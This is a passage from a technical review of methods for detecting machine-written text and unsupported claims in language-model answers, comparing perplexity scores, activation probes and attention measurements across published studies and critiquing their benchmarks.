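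Text that a model has rewritten is also hard to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which covers scientific text rewritten by 23 language model versions, the median AUROC was 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. At a strict threshold, Binoculars caught none of GPT-5's rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.1%. Each method also caught only 0.1% of rewrites by the older GPT-4, while Binoculars caught 30.3% of those by Llama 4 Maverick, which is more recent than GPT-4. The rewriting itself may therefore matter more than the generator's age, because the content and structure still come from a person.

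Detectors with some training now do much better on standard benchmarks. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 on RAID, a large collection of human and machine text, compared with 0.841 for Binoculars. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, keep the idea of measuring a reader's probabilities but train two "soft prompts", which are sequences of vectors that go before the text. One makes machine text more probable to the reader and the other does the same for human text. The score is

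log q(text | machine prompt) − log q(text | human prompt)

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, Jiang and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.957 on RAID, compared with 0.719 for Binoculars. Part of that gap comes from the choice of reader, since Binoculars reached 0.895 with Llama-3.1-8B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's more recent style of training changes the probability patterns that the older methods depend on. Their method also works better on short text, scoring 0.982 on texts cut to 75 tokens, compared with 0.787 for Binoculars. Paraphrasing lowers their method's AUROC on RAID to 0.822.

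High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a trained detector will work elsewhere. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained one classifier in the standard way, and it did well on their own test set. On student essays from other sources, it wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human-written ones. A classifier trained with a different objective wrongly flagged only 0.7% of them and caught about as much machine text.

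It may now be simpler to ask a strong model whether a machine wrote the text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved a mean F1 of 99.2%. The older Qwen2-72B scored 2.5%, with an accuracy of 48.5%, which suggests that it labelled almost everything human. The small models that Zhou and Zhan asked about disaster posts also performed close to chance or below it.

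### Authorship in the reader's activations

Perplexity reduces each prediction to a single number, so the activations behind it might contain more information about authorship. *RepreGuard* (2025) tests this by running 512 pairs of human and machine texts through Llama-3.1-8B. It subtracts the human text's activations from the machine text's at every layer, then uses principal component analysis to find the main direction in which these differences vary. It scores a new text by measuring how far each token's activations lie along that direction and averaging over all tokens and layers. This is close to a linear probe, though it finds the direction without logistic regression.

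The activation method's reported average AUROC is 0.949, compared with 0.890 for Binoculars, on text from four generators of the ChatGPT era. Its advantage is largest on text from Claude-instant. When trained only on text from Google's PaLM, the activation method scored 0.906 on Claude-instant's text, compared with 0.612 for Binoculars.

These comparisons need some caution. Binoculars learns only a threshold from the training texts, and AUROC shouldn't depend on a threshold. Yet its reported AUROC on Claude-instant varies from 0.575 to 0.739 depending on which generator's text was in the training set. The figures therefore seem to include the effect of choosing a threshold, unlike an ordinary AUROC. The choice of reader also matters a lot. The small model Phi-2 scored 0.941, while GPT-Neo-2.7B, about the same size, scored 0.497.

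A direction that separates human from machine text may also reflect superficial features of the text. Zhou and Zhan checked for this on their disaster posts. They trained a probe on the activations of OSM-Det, an existing detector for social media, and raised its AUROC from 0.521 to 0.817. Then they trained a second classifier on seven simple features, such as length and whether the post contained a hashtag or a link. On the comparison between original human posts and plain factual machine posts, the simple classifier scored 0.784 and a probe on activations scored 0.733. The probe's score fell to 0.594 after they removed hashtags, links, user mentions, retweet markers and dashes from the posts, so most of what it had learned was evidently about formatting.

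### Why a weak reader can do well

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) found that smaller readers tend to detect machine text better than larger ones, which suggests that detection doesn't require a good understanding of the content. The study applied DetectGPT's curvature score with 23 readers to text from 15 generators. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.81, while the much larger OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B had 0.58 and 0.45. Training a reader for longer didn't help either. The Pythia models have public snapshots from different stages of training, and the final snapshot was consistently the worst detector.

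Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by how well the scoring models predict human text. A large, fully trained scoring model predicts human text well and often gives a lower probability to text from smaller generators. A small scoring model gives higher scores to text from almost any model of its own size or larger than to human text. The study covered older models and one scoring method, and the results for Phi-2 and GPT-Neo show that size alone doesn't determine how well a scoring model works.

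Still, OPT-125M succeeded as a detector even though such a small model has learned few facts. Its relative OPT-1.3B, which is ten times larger, was no better than random at finding false sentences in GPT-3's biographies, even with all of Zhang and colleagues' corrections. A model can therefore be good at recognising another model's writing but useless for checking whether that writing is true.

### Typical text and true text

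These scores measure how closely a text's word choices match what language models would be likely to produce. Hans and colleagues similarly describe Binoculars as predicting how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. Their edge cases show how this differs from identifying who wrote it. The US Constitution scores 0.76, almost the same as the capybara story's 0.73, because models have largely memorised it. Random strings of tokens average about 1.35, further towards the human end than human writing itself.

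Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is true. Zhou and Zhan note that a person can post a false rumour and an AI system can accurately repeat an official warning. Honesty is just as hard to infer from a perplexity score, since a model can write a sincere answer and a deliberate lie in equally ordinary prose.

High surprise counts as a sign of error in cross-model perplexity, but as a sign of a human writer in authorship detection. Together, the two methods could label an eyewitness's accurate report, full of unusual local names, as human-written but wrong, and a model's fluent repetition of a common myth as machine-written but correct.

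Dividing by the expected surprise doesn't resolve this. Suppose both Binoculars readers assigned the probabilities from the earlier "1942" example, which make the expected surprise 0.39. The correct answer, "1941", has a surprise of 0.11, so it scores 0.27 and looks machine-written. The wrong answer, "1942", has a surprise of 3.0, so it scores 7.6 and looks human. A mistake that the readers don't share therefore makes a model's text look more human.

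Even when every text comes from a model, typicality can interfere with a search for errors. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the average perplexity from 2.6 to 38, with the same generator and prompts. Ranking a mixture of such texts by perplexity would mostly sort them by temperature. Comparing only answers produced by the same generator at the same setting would avoid this particular problem, but outsiders often don't know which settings a closed system uses.

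## Can a reader's activations and attention reveal unsupported claims?

Perplexity can miss an unsupported claim written in ordinary, predictable prose. But if the replay begins with a source document, the reader's activations and attention weights might still reflect a conflict between the claim and the document.

### A probe at the full stop

O'Neill and colleagues tested this using Gemma-2, a family of open-weight models from Google, as the reader. They paired news articles with summaries in which GPT-4.1 had replaced one sentence. Some of the new sentences contained only information from the article, while others contained a detail that GPT-4.1 had been asked to invent. The reader processed the article and summary in one pass, and the researchers trained a linear probe on its activations at the final full stop.

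The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 0.97 on XSum, a set of BBC articles. The strongest alternative was Lookback Lens, which uses the ratio of attention on the source to attention on the answer's earlier tokens. It scored 5 to 8 points lower than the probe, and counting new words and phrases scored about 15 points lower.

Invented details often include a new name or number, which makes them relatively easy to spot. The researchers built a harder test called ContraTales, with 2,000 short stories containing purely logical contradictions. One story introduces Jack, who has been bald for ten years, and then describes his day. In the correct ending he goes to the barber for scalp oil, and in the contradictory one he goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 on ContraTales was 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter reader and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one.

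These scores are less impressive when compared with a detector that flags every story. If half the endings are contradictory, that detector has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The word-counting method scored 0.66 and Lookback Lens scored 0.48, both lower. The probe does find something that those methods miss, but with the 9-billion-parameter reader it beats flagging everything by only 0.08.

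Further training of the reader raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, without any contradictory ones, and then trained a new probe on its activations. The extra training may have taught the model to keep better track of what a story has established. Or the model may only have become familiar with the style of the correct endings, so the contradictory ones stood out. If any of the 1,000 endings came from stories in the test set, the model might also have recognised them.

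### Errors written to order

The biggest weakness of this experiment is that its errors are artificial. O'Neill and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write sentences that looked relevant but contained a made-up fact. A model following that instruction may write differently from one that makes an error unprompted, for example by adding a conspicuously specific detail. They name this as a primary limitation and acknowledge that it could inflate their results. But they also had GPT-4.1 write the supported sentences, so the probe can't succeed just by separating machine text from human text.

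They argue that ContraTales reduces the problem, since a logical contradiction depends less on wording. But another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also wrote those endings on request. Every sentence the probe judged therefore came from one company's models, so the experiment can't show that the probe works regardless of which model generated the text.

The probe did almost as well when the researchers trained it on one news collection and tested it on the other. In the same kind of test, the F1 of the word-counting method fell from 0.78 to 0.42. This shows that the probe does not depend on the articles in one collection, but not that it can handle a different kind of error, because GPT-4.1 had the same instructions for both collections.

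The probe may also partly measure novelty. When the researchers ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages, those rated best supported, consistently contained repetition. Text that repeats its source is nearly always supported, so a measure of novelty would do very well on the news articles. It would do worse on ContraTales, where both endings are new, and the probe's performance follows that pattern.

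The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They took the direction from a probe on Gemma-2-2B and added it to the same model's activations as it summarised news. Pushing the activations strongly towards "unsupported" led to unsupported claims in 86% of summaries. Pushing them strongly the other way reduced this to 35%, but the rate of repetition rose to 84%. So the direction influences this model's writing, though the model may have become more accurate largely by repeating itself. Because the direction came from the same model that wrote the summaries, the experiment provides no evidence that a direction from one model could steer another.

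### Eighteen measurements from seven readers

Natural errors provide a better test, and Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected a large set of them in *RAGTruth*. They gave 2,965 prompts to six models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, which produced 17,790 answers. The models had to answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarise news, or describe a business from structured data and customer reviews. Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of each answer. In one case, the source recommends 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives 20 to 32 weeks. At least one unsupported claim appeared in 43% of the answers.

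Singh and colleagues used this dataset to test seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a combination of four standard classifiers on eighteen kinds of measurement, rather than training a probe on whole activation vectors. The largest group of measurements records how much each attention head attends to the source while the reader processes the answer. Another group records the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens. The researchers also measured the size of the activations at each layer and of the output from each feedforward step. Finally, they used the logit lens, which turns activations from intermediate layers into next-token probabilities, to measure how early the reader's prediction settles.

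A few of the measurements look for a single weak point in an otherwise well-supported answer. For answer token i, the grounding score is the attention it pays to all source tokens, averaged over every head in every layer:

τ_i = (1 / (N_L · N_H)) · Σ_l Σ_h Σ_t α_{i,t}

Here N_L is the number of layers, N_H is the number of heads in each, and α_{i,t} is the weight that head h in layer l gives to source token t. If four tokens scored 0.40, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.36, the average would be a reasonable 0.32, but the minimum would be the third token's 0.12. The system uses the minimum, variance and trend of the scores across the answer.

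Each reader's best AUROC was between 0.814 and 0.837, which suggests that reader size matters little for this task. Singh and colleagues also report results for each of the six generators. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, AUROC ranged from 0.814 on Mistral-7B's answers to 0.849 on GPT-4's. They take this as evidence that the detector doesn't rely on the quirks of any one generator.

That evidence doesn't show that the detector works equally well on every model. According to the paper's limitations section, the processed data had lost the labels identifying the generators, so the researchers created six synthetic groups of 377 answers each. The row labelled "GPT-4" therefore doesn't isolate GPT-4's answers. Arbitrary groups like these would be expected to score similarly even if the detector worked better on some models than others. The training data also included answers from all six generators,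 so the experiment never tested the detector on an unfamiliar one.

### A high score without checking any claims

A more serious problem with the overall AUROC is that error rates in the dataset vary widely by task and generator. By Niu and colleagues' counts, 95% of Llama-2-13B's business descriptions contain an unsupported claim, compared with 5% of GPT-4's answers to questions. Those counts imply that a detector that ignored the claims and ranked each answer by the average error rate for its task and generator would have an AUROC of about 0.84 on the whole dataset, as good as Singh and colleagues' best result.

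Their system isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer, but the format of the source makes the task obvious. Detectors of machine-written text also show that a reader's activations can carry information about authorship. This doesn't prove that the system relies on either cue, but we can't tell from the overall score whether it checks claims or recognises which kinds of answer usually contain errors.

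*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method designed for a model judging its own answers. ReDeEP combines two scores. The first measures how closely the activations for the answer resemble those for the source tokens that certain attention heads attend to. The second measures how much the feedforward steps change the next-token probabilities. Sun, Zang and colleagues treat a large change as a sign that the model is relying on what it learned in training. A low first score combined with a high second score suggests an unsupported claim.

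The table shows ReDeEP's results on Llama-2-7B's answers, as Dubanowska and colleagues measured them.

| Task | Answers with unsupported claims | ReDeEP AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.395 |
| Answers to questions | 52% | 0.636 |
| News summaries | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | | 0.732 |

The combined score is higher than the score on any single task. This can happen because AUROC compares random pairs of good and bad answers, and many of those pairs mix tasks. A detector that gives all business descriptions a high score will get most of the mixed pairs right, even if it can't tell a good description from a bad one. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to the 0.733 and 0.746 that Sun and colleagues report for two versions of their method. A linear probe on the model's activations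 identified the business task perfectly, so the activations contain the information needed for this shortcut.

Singh and colleagues' experiment differs too much from ReDeEP's to support the improvement of 7 to 10 points they report. The ReDeEP figures they cite come only from Llama-2-7B's answers. On answers from Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP's two versions scored 0.818 and 0.824. Singh and colleagues also mixed answers from six generators with very different error rates, and a detector could gain several points by picking up on those differences.

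The test answers probably differ as well. *LUMINA* (2025) describes the dataset as having 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers. Singh and colleagues used exactly 15,090 answers and split them at random into training, validation and test sets, so they seem to have tested on part of the official training data. Every source in the dataset has six answers, and they don't mention keeping each source's answers in the same set. If they didn't do this, over 99% of the test answers would share a source with at least one training answer, and the classifier could have learned which sources tend to cause errors.

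### Another detector inside the system

It is also unclear how much of the performance comes from the reader's internals. One of the eighteen measurements is the score from HHEM, a model that the company Vectara trained to judge whether a source supports a text. Two others are the answer's length relative to the source and the share of words they have in common. Singh and colleagues don't report results without these three, so their experiment can't separate what the activations and attention contribute from what HHEM and simple word counts would achieve alone.

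Their most informative test used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 12,948 claims and source documents not used in training. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. The seven readers scored between 67.1% and 69.9%. MiniCheck, a classifier that checks claims against documents using only the text, scored 75.0%.

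Singh and colleagues attribute the gap of 5 to 8 points to document length. They cut sources to 1,200 characters during training, but those in the new collection average around 3,000. Depending on the reader, between six and nine of their measurements reversed direction on the longer documents. Word overlap, for example, falls when the source is longer, however faithful the answer is. They expect training on longer documents to reduce the gap to between one and three points, but they hadn't tested this. Even if they are right, the text classifier would still be slightly ahead. Using a reader's internals is worth the extra complexity only if they beat such a classifier, and here they didn't, even when combined with HHEM.

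### Why the studies disagree about attention

The two studies of outside readers appear to contradict each other about where the signal comes from. O'Neill and colleagues estimated how much each part of the reader pushed the probe's score up or down. The contributions of individual attention heads fluctuated around zero, and the highest-ranked heads differed between datasets. The feedforward steps had consistent effects, with layers 7 and 8 raising the score and layer 9 lowering it. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, attributed over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers to the two groups of attention measurements.

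Much of that 88% may reflect how many attention measurements there are. The system records two numbers for each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 attention heads, so 1,568 of its 1,647 inputs (95%) are attention measurements. For the other readers, attention makes up 85% to 96% of the inputs. If every input were equally useful, attention's share of the total importance would roughly match its share of the inputs, so the 88% is not evidence that attention is more informative than the other measurements.

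The studies also measured different things. A head's attention weights might differ between supported and unsupported claims even if its output barely affects a particular probe. An appendix by O'Neill and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a classifier on 35 summary measurements, and attention to the most relevant part of the source was among the best predictors of contradictions in ContraTales. This attention measurement mattered less on the news articles, where the similarity between the claim and the source was more useful.

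Another reason may be that attention means something different in a model that is only reading. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed the attention ratio for models checking their own answers. They expected a model to be more likely to make unsupported claims when it attends to its own earlier words instead of the source. A linear classifier using Llama-2-7B's attention during writing had an AUROC of 0.91 on answers to questions and 0.89 on summaries when given the start and end of each passage to judge. A probe on the model's activations performed about as well.

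*LEMON* (2026) explains that the attention assigned to each answer token comes from the position just before it, where the model is about to choose that token. In the generator, this attention helps determine the next token. A separate reader at the same position has not yet processed the next token, so its attention is identical whether Jack gets "a haircut" or "scalp oil". The two endings of that story share most of their words, so their average attention ratios would be nearly the same, which may explain why Lookback Lens did so badly on ContraTales. A probe at the full stop avoids this problem because the reader has already processed the whole claim.

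The direction of the effect isn't consistent across heads either. Singh and colleagues compared the average attention to the source across all heads with a score that gives more weight to the heads that best separate good and bad answers. Weighting raised the AUROC by 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the reader. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the plain average can't have scored above 0.57 for any reader. The idea that models attend less to the source when a claim is unsupported is therefore too simple, at least for models reading text they didn't write.

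### Invented names, dates and citations

Many errors occur in answers that have no source document. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates, citations and similar items in long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes to score every token and gave each item the highest score among its tokens.

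Most of their results concern probes that read a model's own answers, but two of their experiments involve more than one model. In the first, they trained a probe on each of five models, using that model's own answers, and then had the model read answers by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. This directly tests outside readers, and the result is encouraging. However, the readers were not frozen, because the probes included LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. Probes with these adapters generally did better than plain linear probes.

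In the second experiment, only the labelled text moved between models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether its training examples came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers can reuse expensive labels when they build a detector for a new model. Chuang and colleagues instead transferred a classifier. They trained it on Llama-2-7B's attention, then applied it to Llama-2-13B's after fitting a mapping between the two models' attention heads. Each model processed its own answers, so this result doesn't show whether one model's attention can reveal unsupported claims in another model's text. The transferred classifier scored 0.735 and 0.782 on two tests, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for one trained on Llama-2-13B.

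The readers in the first experiment did worse on answers from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller reader may lack the knowledge to classify an obscure fact as correct. A probe could also learn this mistake from their labels, because they counted an item as invented if Claude found too little information to decide. A probe that flagged obscure items would therefore score well, even though some of those items are real.

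The labels are also noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of correct items. Even on a model's own answers, the best probes found only about 70% of invented items in long text at a false-positive rate of 10%. The approach will miss many errors that involve only real things, such as crediting a real scientist with someone else's discovery. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the detectors aren't reliable enough for practical use.

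### Benchmarks with giveaways

Some datasets make detection look far easier than it is. In HaluEval, a popular benchmark, ChatGPT wrote wrong answers to go with correct ones. All seven readers that Singh and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on it. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple measure of word similarity scored 0.98 there without using a model's internals.

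That comparison shows that the right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not that detectors rely on those differences, because their measure uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't normally have. Hussain and Kantarcioglu provide more direct evidence. They trained a probe on how activations change between layers, and it scored 0.96 on the original benchmark. When a model answered the same kind of questions freely, the probe's score fell to 0.62. A near-perfect score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find natural errors.

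Most of the 22 methods they tested on RAGTruth scored close to chance. They report that all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which would mean that none of them works there, but their results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Most of the scores are still far below those that Singh and colleagues obtained. One reason could be that this sample had only 500 answers, while the earlier study trained on more than 10,000. They also describe the sample as news and question answering, and if it contained no business descriptions, the easiest shortcut wasn't available.

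### New kinds of data

A detector that has learned shortcuts should fail when the data changes, and many detectors do. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. With Llama-2-7B, a linear probe scored 0.514, and no other method scored above 0.56. Results were also near chance when detectors were trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, and in many of the tests that trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another.

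These detectors used a model's own activations, but a probe on another model's activations could learn the same shortcuts if it were trained on the same labelled answers. The difference in how the answers were labelled might explain some of the failure. Human annotators marked unsupported claims in RAGTruth, while for SQuAD another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. An answer could be fully supported by the passage and still not match the reference.

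Other tests had better results. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on factual answers had an AUROC of 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics problems, both with Llama-3.3-70B judging its own text. The classifier from Chuang and colleagues scored 0.85 when trained on answers to questions and tested on summaries, and 0.82 the other way round. But both of the classifier's scores depended on knowing in advance which passages to judge. They fell to 0.66 when it scored fixed blocks of eight tokens, which is closer to real use.

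For outside readers, the best evidence on unfamiliar data is still the LLM-AggreFact test, where the seven readers had AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.768. That is well above chance, though some of the performance may come from HHEM. These readers were trained on five quite different datasets, and Obeso and colleagues also trained on varied material, including answers from five models. The detectors that failed to transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD had each been trained on a single dataset. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than the choice between activations and attention, but no one has tested this by varying only the training data.

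## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outside reader?

Obeso and colleagues' probes did almost as well on other models' answers as on the reading model's own. A generator's activations might still contain information about its errors that no outside reader can recover, which researchers call privileged knowledge.

### What the text can't carry

Suppose two models both answer the question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" with "Sunset Boulevard". The first model learned the date in training and would give this answer every time. The second learned only the names of several Lloyd Webber musicals and happened to pick this one. Their activations probably differed as they wrote. An outside reader receives the same question and answer in both cases, so its own activations are identical.

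A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this exact. Let Z be the generator's private state, which here is whether it knew or guessed. Let T be the text the reader receives, including the question, and let A be the reader's activations. If Z can affect A only through T, then

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; T)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If either model is equally likely to have written the answer, Z amounts to one bit. The texts are identical, so they reveal none of that bit, and no reader can recover it, however large the reader is. Now suppose the guessing model begins with "I think" half the time and the other model never does. The text then reveals about 0.31 bits, and that becomes the most any reader can recover. The same limit covers a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

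The limit concerns the generator's state, not whether its answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes correctness as a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. A reader that learned the date can recognise "Sunset Boulevard" as correct without any information about how either model arrived at it. It could also catch a mistake the generator made with complete confidence. An outside reader can therefore be worse at telling what the generator knew but better at finding its errors.

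A reader can also make information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the sense of mutual information, the messages reveal a great deal about the sender's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. In practice they are useless until someone does. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer can actually use:

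I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. The difference between them measures how much X helps those predictors. Decrypting X raises this difference without adding mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a reader's forward pass can have a similar effect, because a probe may find a pattern in the activations that it couldn't find in the raw text.

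The limit is also looser in most experiments than in the two-model example, because the researchers know which generator wrote the text. Unless that model had hidden instructions, anyone with its weights could recompute its activations from the text. An outside reader has different weights, but a probe on the reader can still learn about the generator from its training labels, which show which questions the generator got wrong. The practical question is whether a probe on the generator's own activations predicts errors better than a probe on the reader's when both are trained on the same labels.

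### Two models with different training data

In an early test, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained each model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Such a model might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of two models got right. Both models had 12 billion parameters and the same architecture, but different training data.

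On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of success was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. In both cases, the model that got the questions right had a slightly higher average prediction, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Both predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. On B's successes, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. The researchers call these results mixed but encouraging. A small advantage in one of two cases is weak evidence of privileged knowledge, though the two models were unusually similar, which may have made any difference hard to find.

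### Probes that receive only the question

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a much larger comparison with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. To predict Gemma's errors, for example, they trained separate linear probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and a model built for comparing texts. They used the same labels for every probe, marking whether Gemma had answered each question correctly.

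Like surrogate confidence, these probes never receive the generator's answer, so they can predict only whether the model is likely to succeed.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no general advantage over outside probes in predicting its errors. Gemma's activations were the best predictor of Gemma's errors on factual questions, but also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent questions more informatively. For Llama and Qwen, an outside probe did about as well as their own.

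### Why disagreements matter

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that frequent agreement between the models hid a real difference in these results. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

An invented example shows why this matters. Two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. Both are right on 50% of the questions, both are wrong on 30%, and each is the only one right on 10%. Suppose the reader's activations perfectly reveal which questions the reader would get right, but nothing specific to the generator. Using them to predict the generator's success would still give an AUROC of 0.79. A probe on the generator's activations could get the same score for a different reason, and comparing the scores would show no advantage for either. However, the reader's forecast would be wrong on all of the 20% of questions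 where only one model is right.

The researchers therefore retested the probes on only the questions where the generator and the reader had different results. They kept the original training data, because an outside probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's success. The table shows the own-model probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The figures come from a version of the comparison that adds a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

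| Generator | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions, every model's own probe now outperforms the outside probes. On mathematics, a model's own probe still has no advantage, and on GSM1K the outside probes often do better, although those comparisons used only 142 to 216 questions per pair of smaller models.

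The advantage on facts grows with depth. It is close to zero in the early layers and reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues think this happens because each model retrieves what it happened to learn in training. They suggest that success at mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent. This is plausible, because two models can easily have learned different facts about Lloyd Webber.

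### How large the advantage is

The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the own-model probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. For example, if the outside probe scored 0.50, a 5% advantage would put the own-model probe at 0.525. In AUROC, the three smaller models' advantages are between 0.015 and 0.034 when averaged across layers, and between 0.030 and 0.081 at the best layer.

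The probes are also poor at this task in absolute terms. The reported percentages imply that, averaged over layers, the three smaller models' own probes score about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. The privileged knowledge is statistically detectable, but it barely helps these probes predict which questions the model will get right.

Even this small gap may overstate what the generator's activations add. In a set of disagreements, the reader succeeds exactly where the generator fails, so any information about the reader's own success biases an outside probe toward the wrong prediction. A consistent gap is still evidence that the activations contain something specific to each model, because probes that had learned only general features of the question would not obviously differ in this way.

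Much of what the probes learn is evidently general. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, ran the lists through the generator, and trained new probes. On the factual sets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since nouns like "savings account" give little indication of how hard the arithmetic is.

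### When the reader has the answer too

A replay normally includes the answer, so an outside reader can use its own knowledge to judge it. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 20,000 labelled examples to judge answers. Mistral-7B judged LLaMA-2-7B's answers better than LLaMA-2-7B did.

They also tested whether such a judge learns more than which questions are hard. They replaced the training answers with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so only the question could help predict the label. The resulting judge did about as well as a probe on frozen activations, but significantly worse than a judge trained the same way on the real answers. A classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings, which summarise a text's meaning as a vector, was also competitive with the probe. These results suggest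 that the frozen probe had learned little about whether a particular answer fitted its question, and that most of the improvement came from adjusting the model itself.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, extended the comparison to much larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge both models' answers to MMLU questions, once with only the question and once with the answer included. Their AUROCs were:

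| Model that answered | Model that judged | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Once the answer is available, Qwen judges both models much better than Llama does. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. Whether a model wrote the answer mattered much less than how likely it was to know the right one.

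Averaging over the two generators removes the effect of Qwen being the better judge overall. The models score about 0.01 higher on themselves than on each other when given only the question, and about 0.02 lower on themselves when also given the answer. One pair of models is too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference, but a slight advantage for models judging themselves from the question alone would fit the disagreement results.

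Xiao and colleagues' headline comparison is less informative. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. A judge that always predicted success would do about as well, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right.

Training could have hidden some self-knowledge, so five smaller models also judged themselves and each other without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844. The others scored between 0.587 and 0.717 on their own answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest score was on its own answers, perhaps because it is less likely to notice errors that follow from its own mistaken beliefs.

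### One judge for many models

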